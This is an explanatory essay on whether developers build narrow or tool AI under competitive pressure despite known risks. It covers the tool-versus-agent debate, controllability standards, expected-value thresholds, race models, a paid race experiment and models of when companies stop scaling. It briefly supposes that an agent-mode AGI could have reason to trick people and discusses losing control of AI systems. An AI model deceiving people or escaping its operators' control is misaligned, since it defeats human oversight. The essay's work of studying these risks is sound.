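# Would controllable narrow or tool AI be built under competitive pressure even when its risks are known?

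## Narrow AI, tool AI and the decision to build them

A recurring question in AI governance is whether developers will build a system they know is dangerous. The possibility that a rival will build it first pushes them to go ahead, as does any expectation that they can keep it under control. That expectation is most tempting with narrow AI and tool AI, which several writers have proposed as safer alternatives to autonomous machines that match or exceed human ability.

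A danger counts as known here if the decision-maker accepts, before deciding to build, that a risk of serious harm is real. A warning the decision-maker has heard and dismissed doesn't count. Competitive pressure is what a developer expects to lose by holding back while a rival goes ahead, such as customers or military standing. Because it depends on the developer's expectations, the pressure can be strong even when the rival isn't racing.

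### Narrow, tool, agent, controllable

Narrow AI is AI that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, lists ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. It contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks. The word "narrow" describes only the range of a system's abilities, so a narrow system can be far better than any human within that range.

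A tool AI informs or assists people and leaves decisions and actions to them. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with little human direction. Either can be narrow or broad. For example, a chess program that chooses and plays its own moves is a very narrow agent, while a chatbot that can discuss tax law, chemistry and Portuguese grammar is a very broad tool if it only gives advice.

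Whether the chess program counts as an agent depends on the definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which easily includes the chess program. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that adaptively perform complex tasks, use other software and interact with their environment with little or no human oversight, a description that hardly fits a chess program. The disagreement is harmless as long as nobody assumes that a person makes the decisions whenever a system is narrow.

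*The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the legal problem of halting AI agents, distinguishes agents from chatbots mainly by their direct access to code, file systems, browsers and outside services, which lets them take actions that a chatbot would only describe. The article treats autonomy as a matter of degree. At the lowest level, a system proposes an action and a human approves it. At intermediate levels, systems handle well-defined subtasks, or hand control back when they meet something unexpected. At the highest level, they run continuously and a human can only override them. The same language model can therefore serve as a tool in one product and as an agent in another.

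Even at the bottom of that scale, where software takes no action of its own, a person can hold the final decision and still approve whatever the software suggests, so the software in effect makes some of the decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

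A system is controllable if its operators can direct, limit, correct and shut it down in the conditions in which they use it. An off-switch that works in the laboratory, for example, may be useless once customers run copies of the system on their own machines. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets two requirements for controllability. The system must present its internal or observable state to a controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes. A system is "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. The cause can be as simple as a broken communication link. The specification also classes uncertain states as unsafe, so anyone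 who claims that a system is safe has to show it.

Those requirements apply at every level of automation. An agent can meet them, while even a simple advisory program may not. They do not protect against an operator who wants to do harm, because a perfectly controllable system will carry out harmful instructions too.

### From Google Maps to guaranteed control

People have argued that tool AI is a safer path since at least May 2012. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) objected that the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was assessing whether the institute deserved donations.

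Karnofsky's argument, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints in full, starts from Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change a setting and see another. Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions, which both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences of A and the other actions that score well. An agent executes A. Programmers can swap one final step for the other wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible in practically all existing software. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidate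 answers with their scores. A chess engine such as Rybka is likewise an agent while it plays, but it can also serve as a tool for analysis.

Karnofsky expected the distinction between tools and agents to hold even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argued that an AGI in tool mode would be extremely useful and far safer than the same AGI in agent mode, because it would have no overarching aim and so no reason to trick anyone. Some people had told him that developers would choose agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of other teams. Karnofsky replied that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to slow down to apply the Singularity Institute's theories of friendly AI either. He thought the remedy would be security measures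 that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good reply to the Singularity Institute, but it doesn't refute the prediction that developers will choose agents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading theorist, attacked a different part of the argument, writing in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool doesn't make it much easier to design safely. He argued that a sufficiently advanced "tool" going wrong looks mostly the same as an "agent" going wrong, because in both cases the underlying mathematics had the wrong structure. He didn't deny that tools might have some safety advantage. His longer *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* renamed Karnofsky's proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", meaning systems that work out plans and report them without rewriting their own code.

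Karnofsky later moved some way towards his critics, giving two technical reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. First, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, seemed to make an effective agent much easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. Second, both reinforcement learning and deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers, which the Google Maps example had assumed a user could do. He still saw potential in the tool approach, but also a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

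By 2024, "tool AI" had a second meaning. In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against a race between the United States and China to build AGI, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark defines it as AI "that we can control" and that helps people accomplish specific goals. Unlike Karnofsky's definition, this one doesn't consider who decides and who acts. Tegmark says tool AI could cut road deaths through autonomous driving, but a self-driving car carries out its own choices, so it would be an agent by Karnofsky's definition. AGI doesn't qualify as tool AI under Tegmark's as long as nobody knows how to control it. He wants regulators to demand quantitative guarantees before anyone deploys AGI, and points to jet engines, with a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, with a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year.

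Anthony Aguirre takes a similar line in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, his essay against building AGI. He sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability. The least problematic systems have only one of these to a high degree: a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the Go program, is highly capable. Systems with two need careful management, and Aguirre would forbid full AGI, which combines all three. He says tool AI must be under guaranteed human control. People must be closely involved in what the system does and make the key decisions, and a guarantee must limit the scope of anything it does alone. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of some event, together with a reason to believe the number. His preferred reason is mathematical proof, for instance that a human can always shut the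 program down. When he wrote, such proofs worked for quite short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI-powered proof software to extend them.

These definitions make sense as licensing rules, because a regulator who allows only tools in Tegmark's sense puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulators do. They are much less useful for forecasting. If "tool AI" means AI under guaranteed control, then tool AI is controllable by definition. A forecaster still needs evidence that the system a company is about to build qualifies as a tool, which Yudkowsky doubted and Karnofsky became less sure of. A developer in a hurry also has a strong incentive to conclude that it does. It is therefore safer to use "tool" to describe a division of labour between people and software, and to treat "controllable" as a separate property that somebody has to demonstrate. This is usually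 done with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Four outcomes

The question of whether developers would build tool AI may refer to any of four outcomes. In one, every developer able to build it chooses not to. In another, a developer builds a tool and it stays a tool.

Alternatively, a tool can become an agent after it is built. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described this as ordinary practice. The administrator would write a program to answer a question and, once the answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without causing damage had taken long experience and many errors, and there were still surprises. People disagree about whether competition turns every useful tool into an agent.

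In the remaining outcome, a cautious developer abstains and a rival builds. The result is a very different world from the one in which everybody holds back, even though the cautious developer does the same thing in both. Whether abstaining turns out well therefore depends on what others do, which the developer can only forecast. A developer that builds a tool faces similar uncertainty, since it can't know when it decides whether the tool will remain a tool. Both building and abstaining can end well or badly, and the developer doesn't fully control which happens.

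### When building pays

Simple expected-value arithmetic turns this into a rule. Let V be the developer's gain if the system works and stays under control, and L the developer's own loss in a disaster, written as a positive number. Let R be the developer's payoff from abstaining, and p the chance, as the developer believes it to be, of losing control. Building then has an expected payoff of

(1 − p)V − pL

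and it beats abstaining when this exceeds R. Rearranging gives

p < (V − R) / (V + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure probability, the chance of losing control at which that developer is indifferent between building and abstaining. The rule assumes only two outcomes, success and disaster, and a developer who weighs gains and losses in proportion to their size. A larger L can represent a special dread of catastrophe. The rule also holds the rival's behavior fixed, unlike the race models in the economics of AI safety.

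In the following constructed example, V is 100 and L is 1,000, so a disaster hurts the developer ten times as much as success helps. Only the payoff from abstaining changes from row to row.

| If the developer abstains | R | Break-even failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is lost | 0 | 100 / 1,100 = 9.1% |
| A rival succeeds, at a cost to the developer of 50 | −50 | 150 / 1,100 = 13.6% |
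| A rival tries, with a 10% chance of the same disaster and otherwise the same cost of 50 | −145 | 245 / 1,100 = 22.3% |

The −145 in the last row is the sum of −45 (a 90% chance of losing 50) and −100 (a 10% chance of losing 1,000). The row also assumes that building first would prevent the rival's attempt. A developer that believes its own project has a 15% chance of disaster would abstain in the first two situations and build in the third.

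The rival's possible disaster is a shared hazard, one that harms every competitor whoever causes it. Adding it to the example makes the developer more willing to take a risk of its own, which is an uncomfortable result, but one that depends on the assumption that building first stops the rival. Suppose instead that the rival goes ahead regardless, and that its success no longer causes any loss to a developer that has built its own system. Then one time in ten the rival's disaster strikes whatever the developer does, and the other nine times the developer faces the choice in the second row. The hazard no longer affects the decision, and the threshold drops back to 13.6%. "If we don't, someone more reckless will" is therefore an argument for building only to the extent that building first can stop the more reckless developer.

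The p in the rule is a belief, and using it in a calculation does not make it accurate. Operators of mature safety-critical systems often have to meet reliability thresholds that engineers can quantify. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A developer who puts p at 5% is mostly making a judgement, and a colleague with the same evidence might put it at 20% and reach the opposite decision.

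With R at zero, the break-even probability falls to one in a million, the reactor figure that Tegmark cites, only when L is about a million times V. A private developer weighing its own gains against its own losses will rarely face a ratio that high, since a company can't lose more than it has.

### Losses that fall on other people

L includes only the decision-maker's own loss. It leaves out harm to everyone else, which can be most of the harm from a dangerous technology. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a typical market failure, in which the cost of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim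 suffers the psychological and social harm.

Liability law can add some of those costs back into L by making the developer pay them. According to the same assessment, it is unclear whether existing law will do this for AI. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread across the company that trained the model, those that built it into applications or deployed it, and the people who used it.

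The constructed example shows how far private and social judgement can diverge. If the developer loses nothing by abstaining and believes that p is 5%, its expected payoff from building is 95 − 50, or +45, so it builds. If outsiders would also lose 9,000 in a disaster, the expected payoff for everybody combined is 95 − 500, or −405, and the break-even probability falls from 9.1% to 1.0%. Between those two probabilities, building is rational for the developer but bad for society, even if nobody is ignorant or careless about the danger.

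Benefits can also spill over to the rest of society. If success were worth 1,000 to society, against a total loss of 10,000, the social threshold would be back at 9.1% and the conflict would disappear. For a narrow system that finds new antibiotics, for example, the benefits to others could well exceed the harms to others, and a developer that considered only its own gains and losses would be too cautious from society's point of view. The market failure leads to reckless building only if the harms spill over more than the benefits do.

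Competitive pressure widens the gap in another way. When a developer abstains and loses 50 to a rival, much of that 50 may be a transfer, because the rival gains the customers the developer loses. The loss raises the developer's threshold from 9.1% to 13.6% but leaves society's roughly unchanged. Society's threshold also rises if the rival would put the system to worse use. This concern underlies a strategy that *The Hopium Wars* attacks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a coalition of democracies seeking a clear lead over its adversaries in powerful AI.

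A government deciding whether to build will usually count more of the harm than a company does, because its own citizens are among the potential victims. It still has reason to undercount harm abroad. Bengio and colleagues note that developers in one country often deploy their systems in others, so the people harmed may live where the government that approved the project has no voters or courts.

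## How a race reduces the care each competitor takes

A developer partly determines the chance of losing control by deciding how long to test a system and which precautions to build in. The break-even rule leaves this out because it takes that chance as given. If precautions take time, a rival gives the developer a reason to skip some of them. A project that would be safe enough on its own can therefore become dangerous once someone else starts a similar one.

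In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of how a race reduces the care each competitor takes. They had in mind a race to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful, but the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are.

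### A race in which safety costs speed

Each of n teams starts with a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's level of safety affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

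Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, and how much that improves its chance of winning depends on μ. If μ is 10, one point rarely changes the result, but if μ is 0.1, a team that drops all its precautions always beats a fully safe one.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. The e stands for enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

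The model's prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the easiest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case all the teams are in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

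Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is

ε × se/μ.

The cost comes from the races it would have won anyway, which are a fraction 1/n of the total. In those races its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is

ε × 1/n.

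If the gain is larger than the loss, every team has a reason to cut its safety a little further. The cutting stops when the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

In this model, five teams are more dangerous than two because each team is less likely to suffer from its own low safety. A team suffers from it only if it wins, and with five teams it expects to win only one time in five. Cutting corners helps a team win by the same amount, ε/μ, however many teams compete.

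The teams also gain nothing from the risk they take, because they all give up the same amount of safety and each wins as often as it would if all were perfectly safe. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 in equilibrium, compared with 0.5 if both choose total safety. Both teams know this, but neither can fix it alone. Warning them about the danger would change nothing here, because they have already taken it into account.

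Teams take much more care when enmity is lower. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example, en is 1 and both teams choose total safety. With five teams, e has to fall to 0.2 for the same result. This matters for narrow AI because, if several companies can each make a living from software that reads medical scans, a rival's success harms each of them much less than it would in a race for a machine that could dominate the world economy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and merging also reduces the number of teams.

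### When competitors know where they stand

Teams usually know something about their own strength. If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, the equilibrium is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford precautions, and weak teams gamble. With two teams and e = 1, for example, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while a team with a capability of 2 chooses total safety. The strongest team always wins, so a disaster is likely only when every team is weak. Averaging over all the possible winners gives a disaster risk of

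1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is less than en − e + 1,

and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

When every capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team can win only if it accepts a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, s. It gives up once winning at that level would leave it no better off than letting the leader win, which happens when s − Δ = s(1 − e). The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) runs a 70% risk of disaster, and one who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

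The table shows the disaster risk that the model's formulas give in four situations.

| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout the model. A team that doesn't know it is weak can't respond by taking more risks. Secrecy is safer than openness in the third row, but openness is safer in the fourth, where the teams are less hostile.

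Adding competitors can lower the risk when teams keep their capabilities secret, even in the model best known for the idea that more competitors mean more danger. With e = 0.5, μ = 5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because it is unlikely that all five are weak. I wouldn't base a policy on this, and Armstrong and colleagues say that dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations.

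### Decisive races

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, and each has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety. The chance that state i beats state j is

exp(m·kᵢ)/(exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

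The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. At m = 0, the result is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 99% of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' race.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. When capabilities are unknown or private, the risk always rises with decisiveness (m), unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that is nearly a coin toss, but in simulations it falls slightly once m passes about 20.

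Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, which gives the laggard little reason to gamble, or that they are nearly level, which leads both to cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the first effect is stronger when m is below 6, so openness is safer. Above 6, secrecy is safer, but its advantage doesn't keep growing. For the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe the extreme case of a race without luck, give a risk of about 49.5% with either openness or secrecy.

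Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Much narrow AI is a new version of existing technology, which should make its developers less careful. But the researchers also expect enmity to be low when losing does little harm, as with a next-generation fighter jet or tank, and that should make developers more careful. We can't tell from the model alone which effect is larger for a given product.

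Two extensions of the model increase the risk. In the first, both competitors run dangerous tests, so overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. For two bitter rivals with μ = 1, no knowledge of capabilities and no luck, weighting their safety equally raises the risk from 50% to 75%. In the second, some states mind a disaster less than others. These states take less care, and their more careful rivals respond by taking less care too.

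The historical evidence in the paper is thinner. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe four cases that fit their predictions, one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private capabilities. The missile race of the 1950s is their case of a large gap with private capabilities. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a missile force that didn't exist, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a country can race hard against a rival whose lead is imaginary. But it uses missile counts to measure haste, which don't show how many precautions the engineers skipped, and four cases picked as illustrations can't test a theory.

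### What the race models assume

Both models assume that developers must give up speed for safety, and at a fixed rate. That sacrifice is plausible for a long round of testing before release, but less so for work that makes a system follow instructions reliably, since customers want that too. Where safety work also improves the product, competition can encourage it. Because the rate is fixed, the models also don't show what happens when safety techniques improve and developers respond by taking more risks, which is known as risk compensation.

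Each team chooses only once, so it can't observe a rival's choice and then reward restraint or retaliate against recklessness. In newer models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms choose a speed at every date. A one-time choice reasonably describes rivals who work in secret and learn of each other's decisions too late to respond, but it poorly describes companies that release new AI models every few months.

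More importantly for whether anyone would build, nobody in these models can decline to enter the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. Adding the option to Armstrong and colleagues' model can change the outcome. Take two teams that don't know their capabilities, with μ = 0.5 and e = 0.6. In equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of 0.42 and expects a payoff of 0.29. If one withdrew, the other would have no reason to hurry and would choose total safety. The team that withdrew would then get 1 − e, or 0.40, which is more than it expects from racing. With e = 1, it would get nothing by withdrawing, so it would stay in.

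*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

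All of these conclusions follow from assumptions. Until recently, there was little direct evidence on whether people behave this way when they have money at stake.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

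The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who played unsafe in half the rounds under a 60% maximum therefore had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser faced no such risk, no matter how many unsafe moves they had made.

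*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a theoretical model of the race as a game. When the race is short, the prize is large and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. Below a 33% risk, the competitors as a group do better if they all develop unsafely. Above 78%, they come to develop safely without intervention. Between those levels, they would all do better developing safely but drift into unsafe development. The model counts only the competitors' gains and losses, so an unsafe race below the 33% level could still be bad for everybody else.

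The experiment's prize was smaller, which moves these boundaries, but the conflict is similar. The table gives the expected points for players who make the same move in every round, and the observed share of unsafe moves after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
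| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At 60% and 90%, two players who always play safe earn far more than two who never do, yet more than half of the moves were unsafe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves. They found neither effect, and the results for 60% and 90% were almost identical.

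The researchers added the 10% group afterwards. Its members played unsafe more often, but the groups differed in more than the level of risk. They took part at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk had no significant direct effect after the first round.

In those regressions, which cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, the clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied each other. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This makes sense given the payoffs. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player who expects the opponent to stay safe throughout earns more by staying safe than by always playing unsafe (59 against 48.6), while one who expects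 an unsafe opponent earns more by being unsafe (27.2 against 5.4). Players who chose unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, though this result was only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, players who were behind tended to make more unsafe moves, but this association was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When the player had just played unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated association was reversed. Players get ahead by making unsafe moves, so it is also hard to separate the effect of being behind from the habits of the people who end up there. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these exploratory results shows cause and effect.

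A more basic gap is that every participant had a rival, so there is no group playing alone to compare them with. The unsafe move earned 1.4 points more per round whatever the opponent did, so some people might have chosen it without a race. The experiment is decent evidence that recklessness spreads between competitors, but we can't tell from it how much of the recklessness came from competition.

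### From volunteers to laboratories and states

The volunteers played anonymously for about 20 minutes, for a few pounds. An AI company makes decisions over months, with lawyers, investors and regulators watching, and its managers can call their counterparts at other companies. The volunteers also saw their exact risk on the screen, while no developer of an advanced AI system can know the exact risk it is taking.

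The players may have behaved the same way at maximum risks of 60% and 90% partly because they couldn't calculate whether the risk was worth taking. They had passed a short comprehension test, but a person can understand the rules without being able to do that calculation. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with AI language models and found that a model could recall the rules well and still be poor at working out expected payoffs. A laboratory can hire people to do the calculation, but they would have much worse information to work with than the players had.

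Some evidence suggests that ordinary people are a fair substitute for leaders in experiments. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both the public and elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the pattern. But after they removed unsuitable cases and pooled similar ones, most of the experiments had no significant effect on either group, and two groups will look alike if an experiment affects neither. Among the 28 comparisons in which the experiment did affect the public, elites responded differently in 12. So the similarity may not hold when an experiment affects people's responses.

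The most important difference from the experiment is that, when a hazard is shared, a disaster caused by the winner also harms the loser. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so coming second gave some protection.

One might expect a shared hazard to make everyone more careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model points the other way. Suppose that a disaster ruins only the winner, and that the losing teams get 1 − e whether the winner succeeds or fails. Winning is then worth only s − (1 − e) more than losing, and the same derivation as before gives

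s = μ/n + (1 − e),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 25%. When the hazard is shared, it is 50%. The teams are more careful with a private hazard because losing is a safe alternative, and a shared hazard takes that alternative away.

At e = 1 the two versions give the same result, because a loser has nothing left for a disaster to destroy. The loser of Han and colleagues' short race also gets almost nothing, which is probably why they found that sharing the setbacks didn't change their results. A state that came second in an AI race would normally still have its cities and population, so the volunteers' behaviour may understate the pressure on such competitors to cut corners.

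Other experiments, mostly about climate change, have used hazards that the players share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version, in which groups of six together had to contribute €120 of their own money over ten rounds or risk losing what they had kept. Only about half of the groups succeeded, even when failure meant a 90% chance of losing that money.

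Groups can do much better when they talk and know exactly what is required. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which players could announce non-binding targets and pledges. When groups knew they needed $120, 90% raised it. When they knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, 30% raised $120. Narrowing the range to between $108 and $132 halfway through the game brought the figure to 70%, but with ten groups in each condition, the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

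AI developers are closer to the uncertain groups, since nobody can tell them how much caution is enough. They are also tempted by the prize for finishing ahead of their rivals, which the climate games didn't offer. A player who held back money in those games gained only a few dollars.

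## When a known danger is enough to stop a race

The competitors in the race models and experiments above could choose how much care to take, but they could not call off the race. Economists have recently worked out when stopping is in a company's own interest, if everybody knows that going further might ruin everybody. Their answers depend mainly on how large the danger is compared with the profit from going further, and on whether a company that stops can expect its rival to stop too.

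### Profit growth against the disaster rate

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that scale up a dangerous technology. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster can end both companies' profits for good, but only while at least one of them is still scaling. The yearly rate at which this happens, called the hazard, rises with the technology of whichever company is ahead. A company that stops scaling keeps earning from what it has already built, but it can't start again.

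Suppose that one company considers scaling for a moment longer while its rival's technology stands still. The extra scaling raises all its future profits by some proportion, and it exposes those same profits to the hazard for that moment. The company therefore goes on as long as

proportional gain in profit from further scaling > hazard,

and stops when the hazard catches up. The discount rate drops out because it shrinks the gain and the loss equally.

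In a constructed example, further scaling raises each of two companies' profits by 8% a year. The risk of disaster starts at 5% a year and climbs by one percentage point a year towards 10%. Both companies keep scaling for three years and stop when the risk reaches 8%. Although they know the danger exactly and behave rationally, the accumulated chance that they lose everything is about 18% by the time they stop.

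The two companies would do better to stop together at the start. Suppose that each company's progress also cuts the other's profits by 5% a year. When both scale, each company's profits grow by only 3% a year, which doesn't make up for a hazard of 5%. At a discount rate of 5%, the three-year race leaves each company about 9% worse off than if both had stopped immediately. But if only one company stopped, its rival would still carry on to year three.

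A company may take on this danger even without a serious rival. In the example, a company whose rival never started scaling would also scale until the hazard reached 8%, because its proportional gain is the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in general, the final technology lies between two points. The lower is where such an unchallenged company would stop, and the upper is where a company level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to go no further. The two points can be close. In one of their examples, in which better technology lowers production costs, scaling reaches them after 0.51 and 0.59 units of time, so competition takes the technology at most 15% further.

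All this assumes that stopping ends the danger. An AI model can stay dangerous after its developer stops training new ones, since people can still steal or misuse it. If the hazard persists, the company goes on as long as its proportional gain exceeds

(yearly rise in the hazard)/(discount rate + hazard).

At a hazard of 5%, rising by one point a year, the right-hand side is 10%, so a company with a gain of 8% loses by going a little further. At a hazard of 10%, the right-hand side falls to 6.7% and the same company gains, because a company that already faces a serious danger has less future left to protect. A severe but constant hazard wouldn't stop the race.

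### Whether the rival will follow

When the companies see each other's decisions immediately, they never pass the ceiling. Beyond it, each prefers to stop if the other does, and a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. This reasoning fails if companies learn of each other's decisions late or if the rival might not respond.

If one company stops and its rival doesn't notice, the rival keeps improving and the hazard continues. If the average delay in noticing is long enough, neither company gains by stopping first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. In the constructed example, with the hazard now constant at 10%, the critical average delay is 17.5 years by Fudenberg and Koh's formula. AI companies learn about each other's models much sooner than that, so at these numbers slow news alone is a weak explanation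 for endless racing. Shorter delays can still prolong the race somewhat, because each company would rather the other stopped first.

An agreement to pause can also become harder to enforce over time. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a country secretly resumes work, the faster it can reach the level at which development stopped. That leaves the other country less time to respond. A detection delay that is harmless in the first year of an agreement may be too long in the fifth.

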